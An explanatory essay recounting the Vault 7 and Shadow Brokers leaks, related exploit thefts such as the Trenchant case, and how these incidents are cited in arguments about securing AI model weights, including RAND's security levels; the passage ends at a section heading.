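# The Vault 7 and Shadow Brokers leaks as precedents for the theft of AI model weights

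## The theft of the CIA's hacking tools and the conviction of Joshua Schulte

In March 2017, WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes leaked documents, began releasing a collection of documents and computer code from the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which it called Vault 7. The material described how the agency breaks into phones, computers and other devices. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, had stolen it in 2016. In 2016 and 2017, an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers also released hacking tools belonging to the US National Security Agency (NSA). Both leaks now come up in debates about whether AI developers can prevent the theft of their model weights. The argument is that if leading intelligence agencies could not protect their secrets, a technology company will struggle to protect its own.

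Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's controls. The CIA's equivalent was a stock of exploits and the software built around them. An exploit is code or a technique that uses a software flaw to break into a system. Some exploits rely on a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or damages what they can reach.

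People compare a stolen hacking tool with a stolen AI model because each is a digital file that is expensive to make but cheap to copy. The owner keeps the original, so nothing visibly goes missing. The owner also cannot recall the stolen copy.

### The theft of April 2016

The fullest official account of the theft is the U.S. Department of Justice's February 2024 press release, *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, which is based on court documents and trial evidence. It gives the prosecution's version of events. A jury accepted the core of that version in 2022, but Schulte has maintained his innocence.

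Schulte worked from 2012 to 2016 as a software developer in the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence (CCI), which carries out computer espionage relating to foreign governments and terrorist organisations. The tools he and his colleagues wrote included some for operations in which a person with access to the target's network helps the hackers get in. For a time he also helped administer a server and the programs that the developers used to build their tools. This role mattered more to the theft than his programming did, because administrators control who can open what.

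In March 2016, the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence (CCI) moved Schulte to a different branch after disputes with another developer, which took him off one of his projects. In April he used his administrator powers to restore his own administrator rights over that project, and the agency noticed. CCI's leaders ordered that administrator rights be transferred immediately from the developers, including Schulte, to another division. He also received a warning about granting himself rights that the agency had revoked.

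The CIA caught Schulte's first misuse within three weeks and revoked the rights he had abused. But he had already secretly opened an administrator session on one of the servers, and it remained usable. On 20 April 2016, after the other developers had left the office, he used it to restore his rights, break into the backups and copy the entire archive of CCI's tool development. He then returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files that might have given him away.

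The theft required no break-in from outside. Courthouse News reported that prosecutors at the 2022 trial accused Schulte of using a backdoor password to reach material on offline servers, which held what they called the CIA's "most protected technical secrets". Keeping a server off the internet does very little to stop someone who works in the building and has a working administrator session, although it does a lot to stop remote attackers.

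The Justice Department does not explain how the files got from the office to Schulte's home. It says he sent them to WikiLeaks from his home computer using Tails, an operating system designed to leave few traces on a machine, and Tor, a browser that hides where a connection comes from. WikiLeaks recommended both tools to potential leakers. He had finished sending the files by 5 May, and he wiped and reformatted the computer's hard drives. By November, about four months before any of the files became public, he had left the agency and moved to New York.

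### What WikiLeaks released

WikiLeaks made 26 disclosures between 7 March and November 2017, under the names Vault 7 and Vault 8. The first consisted of nearly 8,000 pages of internal CIA discussions about hacking techniques used between 2013 and 2016, according to Reuters' *U.S. Intel and Law Enforcement Agencies Were Aware of CIA Breach* (2017).

The phone hacking tools drew the most attention. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *CIA contractors likely source of latest WikiLeaks release, say US officials*, the documents described how CIA hackers could get into iPhones and Android devices and capture text and voice messages before they were encrypted. This meant the hackers did not need to break a messaging app's encryption. Other tools worked on Windows and Apple computers or rerouted traffic passing through internet routers. One, called Weeping Angel, turned certain Samsung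 televisions into microphones while they appeared to be off. Another, Marble, disguised the CIA's code so that investigators could not trace it to the agency.

The manuals for a CIA project called Brutal Kangaroo describe using infected USB drives to get into networks with no internet connection and carry data back out. The CIA therefore understood how removable media could bypass a network's isolation, yet its own development network had no effective controls on removable media at the time.

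Most of what WikiLeaks published was documentation. By October 2017 it had released detailed descriptions of 35 tools, mainly user and training guides with a limited amount of source code. The material came from two parts of the CIA's development network: Stash, where programmers stored their code, and Confluence, where they wrote notes to one another. Readers could learn what the CIA was able to do, and targets could learn what to look for, but for the most part nobody could download working tools. WikiLeaks had said from the start that it would hold back the cyberweapons' code. But a secret tool loses much of its value once its targets know how it behaves, even if they can't run it. An internal CIA audit counted 91 tools as compromised, out of more than 500 in use in 2016.

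### The task force's findings

Those figures on what WikiLeaks had published by October come from the CIA itself, which set up an internal task force after the first disclosures. The task force reported to the director on 17 October 2017, and Senator Ron Wyden's office has posted a heavily redacted copy of the *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) on its website. The report is unusually harsh for an agency's account of itself. Because it was meant for internal use only, the task force had little reason to make the CIA look better or worse to the public.

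The task force called the theft the largest data loss in CIA history. It estimated that between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes were taken, which it converted to between 11.6 million and 2.2 billion pages of text. It said it could not determine the size of the loss because the CIA had no reliable record of what was taken. The stolen files were on DevLAN, CCI's software development network, which had no user activity monitoring, so nobody recorded and reviewed what each user did there to detect misuse. DevLAN also lacked what the task force called a robust server audit capability. The task force described some of its statements about the scope and timing of the loss as "educated assumptions".

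Other weaknesses made the theft easier. Users shared administrator-level passwords, which makes it harder to limit what one person can do and to establish who did it. There were no effective controls on removable media. Old data stayed available to users indefinitely, so a single copy could include years of work. Most of the sensitive cyber weapons were not compartmented, meaning that access was not restricted to what each person needed for their own work. The task force's account suggests that what prosecutors called the "most protected technical secrets" were poorly protected from the people who worked with them. CCI had also neglected to prepare packages of countermeasures in case its tools became public.

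DevLAN had nevertheless passed certification and accreditation, and the task force agreed with CCI that the network met all agency requirements at the time of the breach. This was possible because the CIA held different kinds of systems to different standards. Its enterprise network, which staff use across the agency, had strong safeguards that the CIA had been early in adopting. "Mission systems", which individual parts of the CIA built and ran for their own operations, were not required to have the same protections. Their owners had argued for years that they needed this freedom to work quickly. The task force called the result "shadow IT" and complained that it let the owners decide how, or whether, to police themselves. No single officer had the power to ensure that every system was secure, so nobody was accountable for those that were insecure.

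This makes blame hard to place. The task force wrote that CCI's daily security practices had become "woefully lax" and that, in its hurry to build weapons, CCI had neglected the security of its own systems. But it thought it unfair to fault CCI's current managers, most of whom had arrived after the theft. It also faulted the wider agency, which had seen other parts of the US government suffer repeated breaches and knew which safeguards it needed, but was slow to extend them to mission systems because of what the task force described as resource choices and cultural resistance.

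The CIA's programme for catching untrustworthy employees included frequent security reviews of "privileged users" of the enterprise network, whom managers had entrusted with elevated powers. The reviews left out privileged users of mission systems and developers with extraordinary access. Schulte, a developer with administrator rights on a mission system, fits that description almost exactly. Medical staff, human resources, security, counterintelligence and line managers also did not always combine what they knew about worrying behaviour. The WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report lists among the agency's failures that it did not recognise, or did not act in a coordinated way on, warning signs about a person or persons with access to secrets. The warning to Schulte in April 2016 looks like an example, though the public text does not connect the two.

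The task force wanted zero-day exploits and offensive tools to be protected more strictly than other classified information. It recommended separating the knowledge, the tools and the people from one another with physical and technical barriers as well as rules, and giving access only to those who strictly needed it. DevLAN had worked in nearly the opposite way. In the task force's view, a culture of creativity and collaboration there had too often taken priority over security.

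### How the CIA found out

The report acknowledged that if someone had stolen the data for a hostile state and kept it quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It added that the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems.

DevLAN had no monitoring that would raise an alarm, and Schulte had deleted logs that might have helped anyone looking for a theft, so whether the CIA found out depended on who he gave the files to. WikiLeaks exists to publish, so sending it the files more or less guaranteed that the CIA would eventually learn of the theft. A foreign intelligence service would have had strong reasons to stay silent, since it could study the tools, defend against them and perhaps reuse them for as long as the CIA believed they were secret.

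This means that a clean record on an unmonitored system is very weak evidence that nothing was taken, although it doesn't show that such a silent theft took place. The publicly known thefts also overrepresent thieves who wanted an audience. Once investigators knew about the theft, they could reconstruct much of it. The task force could date it only to spring 2016, but prosecutors later described to a jury what Schulte had done on a particular day.

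Accounts differ on when the CIA learned of the loss. The CIA task force wrote that the agency realised it only with WikiLeaks' announcement in March 2017, almost a year after the theft. But on 8 March, the day after the first disclosure, unnamed intelligence and law enforcement officials told Reuters that they had known since the end of 2016 about a breach at the CIA that led to the publication.

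Both statements could be loosely true. Some officials may have seen signs of a breach in late 2016 without knowing what had been taken or from which network, while the task force may have been referring to firm knowledge of the DevLAN loss. If the two do conflict, the task force's account is more credible. It had seven months to investigate, and the date it gave was more embarrassing for the agency. The anonymous officials spoke to Reuters a day after the news broke and said investigators were focusing on contractors as the likely source, but Schulte, whom a jury later convicted, had been a CIA employee. Even by the officials' timetable, about eight months passed between the theft and the first awareness of it, and nothing in their account suggests that a safeguard on DevLAN detected it.

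### Three trials and a 40-year sentence

Suspicion soon shifted from contractors to Schulte. The FBI interviewed him several times in March 2017 and searched his New York apartment the same month. According to the Justice Department, he repeatedly lied to the agents, denying the theft and making up ways the files could have left CIA computers. Agents arrested him that August on charges of possessing child sexual abuse images, which they had found on his computer during the search. A grand jury did not indict him over the leak until June 2018.

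The first trial on the leak charges opened in February 2020. The jury convicted Schulte of contempt of court and of making false statements to the FBI, but it could not agree on the espionage and hacking counts, and the judge declared a mistrial on those. Schulte represented himself at the retrial in June and July 2022 and argued that he was a scapegoat. "They first singled me out as the guilty party then worked backward," he told the jury, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former CIA agent accused of sending classified information to WikiLeaks*. Courthouse News reported that in his closing argument he said prosecutors had produced no hard "forensic artifacts" and called their case "riddled with reasonable doubt".

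After more than three days of deliberation, the jury found Schulte guilty on all nine remaining counts. He asked the judge, Jesse Furman, to acquit him for lack of evidence. In August 2023 Furman threw out one count, obstruction of justice, but otherwise let the verdict stand (Reuters, *Ex-CIA employee's conviction in big secrets leak is largely upheld*, 2023). He ruled that Schulte had lied to investigators without intending to obstruct a grand jury, and that there was ample evidence for the espionage and hacking counts. Later government statements therefore list eight counts, four of espionage and four of computer hacking, rather than the nine in news reports from 2022. In September 2023 a third jury convicted Schulte on the charges concerning child sexual abuse images, which were unrelated to the leak.

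On 1 February 2024 Furman sentenced him to 40 years in prison, followed by supervision for life. *A record sentence in the 'Vault 7' leak case*, published by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP), which defends journalists' legal rights, breaks the sentence down by count. Three blocks of ten years cover seven of the eight espionage and hacking counts. Another three years and four months cover the last hacking count and the contempt and false statements counts from the 2020 trial. The remaining six years and eight months are for the unrelated offences, though headlines tend to attribute all 40 years to Vault 7. Some of the counts behind the other 33 years and four months concern what Schulte did in jail after his arrest, when he used smuggled phones to email classified information to a reporter and planned to publish more in what he called an "information war".

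Schulte's sentence is still the longest that any American court has given for disclosing defence secrets outside ordinary spying for a foreign state. The next longest for a civilian leaker was the 63 months given to Reality Winner, an NSA contractor. Prosecutors had asked for life, arguing that Schulte had more in common with Americans who spied for Moscow than with people who pass documents to journalists. Furman said that Schulte had acted out of "anger, spite and perceived grievance", without any sense of altruism. The largest breach in the agency's history began with a grudge over an office dispute, a motive that can arise in any workplace.

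The U.S. Department of Justice says the leak cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars, immediately damaged its ability to gather foreign intelligence, and put its personnel, programmes and assets at risk. A former CIA deputy director called it a "digital Pearl Harbor" in his testimony. These claims come from the injured party and from prosecutors who were seeking a life sentence, and the department gives no breakdown of the cost. It is still easy to believe that the leak hurt the agency, since the CIA had to treat dozens of its tools as known to its adversaries and had no countermeasures prepared.

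The status of any appeal is unclear. Matthew Russell Lee of Inner City Press reported in *In Josh Schulte Case Press Won Some CIPA Unsealing Now Electronics Sold* that on 18 July 2025 Furman refused to delay the forfeiture of electronics seized from Schulte's apartment "pending appeal". Lee did not specify whether that appeal concerned the convictions or only the forfeiture.

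## The Shadow Brokers leak and the damage done by stolen NSA tools

The Shadow Brokers began publishing about seven months before WikiLeaks released its first CIA documents. While WikiLeaks mostly released manuals and notes, the Shadow Brokers published working programs that anyone could download and run. The programs caused far more visible damage than anything in Vault 7.

### From the auction to EternalBlue

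The Shadow Brokers appeared in mid-August 2016 and invited the public to bid for the "cyber weapons" of the Equation Group, the security industry's name for a highly skilled team of hackers. Researchers believe this team is Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA's hacking unit. The Shadow Brokers posted part of their collection openly and kept the rest encrypted. They wanted half a billion dollars to release the remainder to everyone, and losing bidders would not get their money back. Most people regarded the auction as a ploy for attention, according to Fortune (2016).

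Even the free sample was useful to attackers. It included EXTRABACON, an exploit for Cisco's security equipment, which someone later modified to work on newer versions of Cisco's software, as De Tomas Colatin notes in *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*.

In December the group cut its price to about $780,000 for the whole lot. On 8 January 2017 it published a listing of its file directories, which showed that it held a family of Windows exploits with names beginning "Eternal". Four days later it posted what it called a final message, along with 61 Windows files. It returned on 14 April with its most damaging batch, titled "Lost in Translation", and a complaint in broken English, quoted by Fortune (2017), that nobody had paid it "for just to shutup and going away".

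The April batch included EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in SMB, the part of Windows that lets computers share files over a network. An attacker who could reach a vulnerable machine over the network could run any code on it without the user clicking on or opening anything. A program carrying EternalBlue could therefore copy itself from one computer to the next without human help.

The NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years, according to The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017). Agency staff thought the flaw so dangerous that they considered telling Microsoft about it, but the NSA kept using the tool and warned Microsoft only after losing it. The Register's *While Microsoft griped about NSA exploit stockpiles, it stockpiled patches* (2017) dates the tip-off to around January 2017 and strongly hints that it came from the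 NSA. The warning must have come before the exploit was online, although The Next Web implies otherwise, because Microsoft released its fix for supported versions of Windows on 14 March, a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

On 12 May 2017, four weeks after the leak, ransomware called WannaCry began spreading through EternalBlue. It locked victims' data and demanded payment to unlock it. The attack hit more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries, according to MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017), and crippled hospitals and banks.

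The White House blamed North Korea that December. Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser, wrote that the attack had "cost billions", as reported in Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is 'Directly Responsible' for the WannaCry Cyber Attack* (2017). US prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, with conspiring to carry out WannaCry and other attacks, according to the Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged in Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyberattacks*. No court has tested these allegations.

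NotPetya followed on 27 June. It looked like ransomware, but its makers had designed it to destroy data, and paying the ransom did not recover it. It started in Ukraine through a tampered update to an accounting program and spread to multinational companies such as the shipping firm Maersk. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military in February 2018, and in 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

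The damage estimates are rough. A White House assessment, which Bossert confirmed to Wired in 2018, put NotPetya's cost at more than $10 billion. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) says that WannaCry and NotPetya each caused billions of dollars in damage. *The Story of Jian* (2021), by Eyal Itkin and Itay Cohen of the security company Check Point, gives a much lower figure for WannaCry, hundreds of millions. Neither Axios nor the Check Point researchers explain where their numbers come from. Not all of NotPetya's cost can be attributed to the NSA's tools either, because the program had other ways of spreading.

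Microsoft had released its fix in March, before both attacks, but two months later many computers still did not have it. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, acknowledged in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) that updating can be "a formidable practical challenge" for organisations with large and varied systems. Some victims also ran versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. The company had built a fix for one of these, Windows XP, in February, but as The Register pointed out, it made that fix generally available only after WannaCry had struck.

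Installing the update did not fully protect an organisation from NotPetya. The program also collected passwords from the computers it infected and used them to log in to others, so one unpatched machine could endanger patched ones on the same network. EternalBlue stayed in use for years. In 2019 the New York Times reported, in a passage quoted by the military news site Task & Purpose, that state hackers in North Korea, Russia and China had adopted it.

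Smith's post, published two days after WannaCry began, is an early and often repeated statement of the lesson. He compared the theft of the NSA's tools to a theft of Tomahawk cruise missiles from the US military. He also mentioned the CIA's losses and argued that governments should report software flaws to the vendors instead of stockpiling them. Microsoft had an obvious interest in this argument, because WannaCry exploited a flaw in its own product and the company had been slow to share the Windows XP fix.

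Comparing the leak to a missile theft conveys how serious the loss was, but nobody can copy a stolen missile and give it to the whole world, as the Shadow Brokers did with EternalBlue. However, a software update can disable an exploit on any machine that receives it, and there is no similar remedy for a stolen missile.

### The unknown source

No one has been convicted of supplying the Shadow Brokers. Accounts of the leak often mention two people who worked for the NSA and went to prison for taking secrets home during the same period. Harold Martin, a contractor, pleaded guilty in 2019 to one count of wilful retention of national defence information and received nine years. Nghia Pho, a developer in TAO, pleaded guilty to the same offence in 2017 and received five and a half years. Neither man was charged with passing anything to the Shadow Brokers or anyone else.

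Agents arrested Martin in late August 2016, and the Shadow Brokers kept posting for months while he was in custody. He can't have written those messages, but someone else could have obtained files from him.

An insider could have supplied the tools deliberately. Images that the Shadow Brokers published in January 2017 showed files on what was probably a USB drive, which suggests that someone had carried them by hand. The group also knew about NSA staff. In April 2017 it correctly identified Jake Williams, a security expert who had written about the group, as a former member of TAO, which he had never publicly disclosed, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*. But a foreign service that had penetrated the agency might have known this as well.

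The tools may also have leaked through carelessness. In September 2016 Reuters reported that investigators were looking into a "mistake" by an NSA operative who, during an operation, had left the tools on a remote computer where outsiders could have found them.

In *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2017) favoured a foreign intrusion as the explanation. He reasoned that the culprit had to be able to hack the NSA and willing to publish the results. He thought Israel and France capable but unwilling to anger Washington, and North Korea and Iran probably not capable. That left Russia and China, and China was then trying to improve its relations with the United States. Most observers had suspected Russia when the first files appeared, but Schneier objected that the tools would have been worth more to Russia if it had kept them secret. He reached no firm conclusion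 about which country it was. His case for a foreign state is plausible, but he assumes that the thief had to break into the NSA. Someone who found the tools on a careless operative's server, or on an employee's home computer, would have needed much less skill. The explanations can also overlap, since a foreign service may have stolen files that an insider had already taken home.

### Copies that nobody announced

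The Shadow Brokers publicly announced that they had NSA tools, but at least one other group had obtained an NSA exploit years earlier and kept it secret.

In early 2017 a security team at Lockheed Martin, the American defence company, caught an unknown Windows exploit in use and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March and attributed the exploit to APT31, a Chinese hacking group. The exploit, known as Jian, let an intruder who already had limited access to a computer take full control of it. Four years later, Itkin and Cohen searched for other programs that shared some of its unusual features, which led them to the files the Shadow Brokers had published. Jian was a copy of an NSA exploit called EpMe, which dated from 2013 or earlier.

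Jian and EpMe arranged data in memory in the same way and contained the same arbitrary values, including a two-character string that made no sense in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. One almost certainly derived from the other, and several clues indicate that EpMe came first. Both named a window "h", as the Equation Group's exploits had done since 2008. Jian also contained code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw that the two programs exploited. That code had a purpose in the NSA's toolkit, where EpMe shared components with another exploit that did work on Windows 2000. APT31's programmers seem to have copied it without understanding what it was for.

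The core of Jian was dated October 2014, so APT31 had the NSA's exploit almost two years before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Itkin and Cohen concluded that the group had obtained the actual program files, in both 32-bit and 64-bit versions. APT31 might have captured them when the NSA attacked a Chinese target or a third party's network that APT31 was also watching, or it might have broken into the NSA's own infrastructure. A break-in would mean the NSA had failed to guard its tools. But if APT31 captured them on a network the NSA was hacking, the agency exposed them by using them, and stricter security on its own systems would not have helped.

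From March 2016, a second Chinese-linked group, Buckeye, used a version of the NSA's DoublePulsar, a backdoor that gives an intruder continued access to a computer. *Buckeye*, by the security company Symantec, reports that the first known attacks hit targets in Hong Kong and Belgium. Symantec thought the group had most likely rebuilt the tool from network traffic captured during an NSA operation. The group never used the NSA's framework for managing such tools, which suggests that it had only a few of them. Buckeye's case is weaker evidence of theft than Jian, because the group may never have held the NSA's files.

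Acquiring hacking tools secretly and releasing them publicly do different kinds of harm. Buckeye had few known targets and probably wanted information, but nobody warned those targets, and the flaws stayed unpatched. The April 2017 release gave the tools to criminals and hostile states at once, but it also let defenders study them. It helped expose the earlier copying too, since Itkin and Cohen could recognise Jian as a clone only because the Shadow Brokers had published the original. Jian's origin became public more than six years after the date in its code.

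### Peter Williams and the sale of exploits to Russia

Similar losses continued after 2017. Peter Williams, an Australian, worked for his country's equivalent of the NSA before joining Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that builds exploits for the US government and its allies. In April 2022, he used the name "John Taylor" to contact Operation Zero, a Russian broker that buys exploits and resells them to customers including the Russian government. Over three years, he sold it eight components under contracts that promised him more than $4 million.

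Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection. Williams copied the code onto a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney, moved it to a personal computer and sent it to the buyer, as the journalist Kim Zetter describes in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. The copying set off no security alerts. Like Schulte, Williams was an insider, but he also had authority over the people who were supposed to find the thief. He became general manager in October 2024, the same month the company learned that a foreign broker had some of its code. Trenchant put him in charge of the employee running the internal inquiry, which concluded that nobody had breached the network.

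The company then fired one of Williams's subordinates, and prosecutors say Williams stood by while the man took the blame. In June 2025, Williams agreed to sell another tool for $500,000, days before he met the FBI to discuss the thefts. He confessed that summer, when agents confronted him with their evidence.

Williams pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets, and on 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts his employer's loss at $35 million, a figure that seems to have started as Williams's own estimate of what two of the tools were worth. Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay* reports that the court later ordered him to pay $10 million in restitution. His lawyer argued that the exploits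 were commercial products, not classified government tools, and that Williams had sold only those he thought least likely to cause harm.

Williams had no say in where the tools went next. US officials say that Operation Zero resold some of them to at least one unauthorised user. Williams had discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians, but he still sold at least one more tool after that.

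A kit of 23 iPhone exploits may be connected to the Williams case. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) reports that three groups used the kit in turn during 2025: a surveillance company's customer, then suspected Russian spies targeting Ukrainians, and by the end of the year criminals operating from China, who used it to steal cryptocurrency. According to Schneier's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026), two anonymous former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of the kit. That makes Williams an obvious suspect, but nobody has shown publicly that he sold it, and Google's researchers could not establish how it had spread.

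## The argument from the leaks to model weights

The CIA, the NSA and Trenchant all lost software that they had every reason to keep. People who worry about the theft of AI models treat losses like these as a forecast. Set out in steps, their argument runs as follows:

1. The CIA and the NSA had strong reasons to protect their hacking tools, and a great deal of money and expertise to do it with.
2. They lost the tools anyway.
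3. AI developers protect their model weights no better than the agencies protected their tools, and they face attackers who are at least as capable.
4. So a capable state that wants a developer's weights will probably steal them, unless security improves greatly.

Nobody disputes that the tools leaked. The claims specific to AI are all in step 3, which combines a claim about how well companies defend themselves with one about who will attack them. The conclusion also makes an exception, "unless security improves greatly", and people who accept the rest of the argument disagree about whether anyone can improve security that much.

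### Weak defenders and strong attackers

The leaks can serve as evidence that defenders are weak. If the CIA could not stop one of its own programmers from copying its archive, a company may not be able to either. They can also serve as evidence that attackers are strong, because the leaked files show what tools a state intelligence service like the CIA has for breaking into other people's systems.

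These readings depend on different facts. How Schulte got at the files matters a great deal to whether a company would catch an employee copying its weights, but it has no bearing on what a hostile state could do to that company from outside, since EternalBlue would have worked just as well however it had leaked from the NSA.

The research organisation RAND (2024) uses the leaks in both ways in its report on securing model weights, but it puts much more emphasis on the strength of attackers. The report lists 38 ways of stealing weights and gives real cases for most of them. It cites EternalBlue and press coverage of Vault 7 in its entry on the discovery and use of zero-days. According to that coverage, the CIA had zero-days that gave it access to most common makes of phones, computers, routers and web browsers. A related entry covers the NSA exploit that the Chinese group APT31 copied.

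RAND argues that the size of such a collection changes the defender's problem. A company that stacks several independent defences can hope to stop an attacker with two zero-days, because a flaw in one layer leaves the others intact. An attacker with fifty may have one for every layer, and another for the monitoring software meant to detect the attack. Such a collection also stays useful for years. An earlier RAND study found that a median of five years passed between an exploit developer finding a zero-day and someone outside finding it.

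RAND devotes one sentence to the leaks as evidence of weak defences. It observes that even organisations that invested heavily in security have suffered severe breaches, and lists US intelligence agencies first among its examples. A footnote cites newspaper reports on the NSA and CIA leaks, but the report does not explain how the agencies lost their tools.

Schulte is also missing from its examples of insiders who helped a foreign power, which include Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade, and Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who said he did it for the money. The omission makes sense in a list of ways states recruit help, because Schulte, as far as anyone has shown, acted on a grudge.

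### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines security by the attacker it has to stop. It sorts hacking operations into five categories by their resources and skill, and gives each a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, gave rough figures for the attackers in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The table combines his figures with some of the protections RAND lists for each level.

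| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Rough resources for one operation | Examples of protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try one trick on everybody | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive actions |
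| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dozens of people and up to $1 million, or an employee's own access | Restricted software interfaces to the weights, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hundreds of people, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Possibly thousands of people and $1 billion | A completely isolated network for stored weights, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

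RAND's security levels do not cover insiders until SL3, although RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A disgruntled employee such as Schulte is therefore an SL3 threat, two levels below the operations that SL5 is supposed to stop.

RAND defines even SL5 cautiously. A system at the lower levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible for the time being and expected developers to need help from the national security community to reach it.

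The 32 experts whom RAND interviewed largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that known attacks on well-run companies rule out the idea that standard industry practice is enough. He thought the claim that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation was also slightly overstated, because states have sometimes wanted a secret badly and failed to get it.

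A state may want a company's weights without wanting them very much. Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, gives the example of a company that is number 400 on China's list of targets, for which SL4 might be enough. The prediction that theft is probable applies most clearly to developers near the top of the list, where Ladish expects the leading AI companies to be.

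His talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, also contains one of the few public estimates of how well those companies protect themselves. In February 2024 he guessed that most were between SL2 and SL3. Nevo said later that year that even in the companies he thought took security most seriously, hundreds of people had access to the weights. He gave the example of a chief executive who has 50 employees able to copy the weights and is 98% confident in each of them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%, which leaves a nearly two in three chance of a leak. The 98% is an assumption, so the calculation doesn't measure the real risk at any company, but it shows how quickly small doubts about individuals add up.

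These assessments are from 2024, and companies have done more since. The assessments support the claim that developers were poorly prepared for a determined state, but they don't establish that developers were worse protected than DevLAN, which had shared administrator passwords and no user monitoring.

### Who makes the argument, and from which cases

Vault 7 is less prominent in the best-known versions of the argument than its fame would suggest. Several influential advocates draw the same conclusion from other breaches.

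Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the most widely read version of this argument in 2024. The chapter "Lock Down the Labs" of his *Situational Awareness* lists what states and lesser attackers have done, including breaking into an atomic weapons programme whose network had no outside connection and altering Google's source code. He mentions the 22 million security clearance files that hackers took from the US government, but neither Vault 7 nor the Shadow Brokers. His argument is mostly about the strength of attackers. He expects foreign intelligence services to make AI their first priority once they grasp its military importance, so he treats past espionage as a minimum for what is coming.

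Ladish also uses the clearance files. He explains that the theft also exposed CIA officers posing as diplomats, because they were conspicuously absent from the database, and the United States had to bring some of them home. His other main government case is the F-35 fighter. China obtained many of its designs by breaking into the less secure of the many companies that worked on it, and used that access to reach others. He does mention that the NSA has "been hacked too" to caution against leaving AI security to the government, but he doesn't specify an incident.

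In his interview, Nevo comes close to the numbered argument, also without naming either leak. He describes SolarWinds, an operation attributed to Russian intelligence. The hackers tampered with a software company's updates and got into more than 200 targeted organisations, including several US government departments, where they went undetected for about 14 months. He concludes from this and similar cases that most US national security agencies have failed to prevent breaches, and that protecting anything from a dedicated, well-funded attacker is extremely hard.

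These precedents support an argument about theft by foreign states better than the Vault 7 and Shadow Brokers leaks do, because in each of them the likely culprit is a foreign state that got in from outside. The Vault 7 thief was an employee, and nobody knows who took the NSA's tools.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security, relies more on evidence about the AI companies themselves. It calls all the leading American labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. It cites a Google engineer who took AI trade secrets for Chinese firms and a hacking group that sent phishing emails to OpenAI employees. It also reports a much stronger claim, from unnamed insiders at the labs, that states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. If that were true, the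 argument's prediction would already have come true and nobody would need the CIA as a precedent. But anonymous testimony is weak evidence for so large a claim, and an employee who suspects a theft may be unable to confirm it.

*Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article about a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, mentions the Shadow Brokers by name. Nolan describes the leak of the NSA's tools and their later use in WannaCry and NotPetya just after introducing Hamza Chaudhry, who leads work on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute. She quotes him only on a "governance gap" and on how autonomous AI agents can act in ways their operators do not foresee. The account of the Shadow Brokers is hers, although it may reflect what he told her.

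Nolan cites the leak to make a different point, that government hacking tools end up in the wrong hands, and doesn't mention stolen weights there. But the two subjects are closer for a model like Mythos, because whoever stole its weights would have something that could produce new exploits, which the Shadow Brokers never had.

### Four conclusions about what to do

People who find the argument convincing have gone on to recommend nearly opposite policies.

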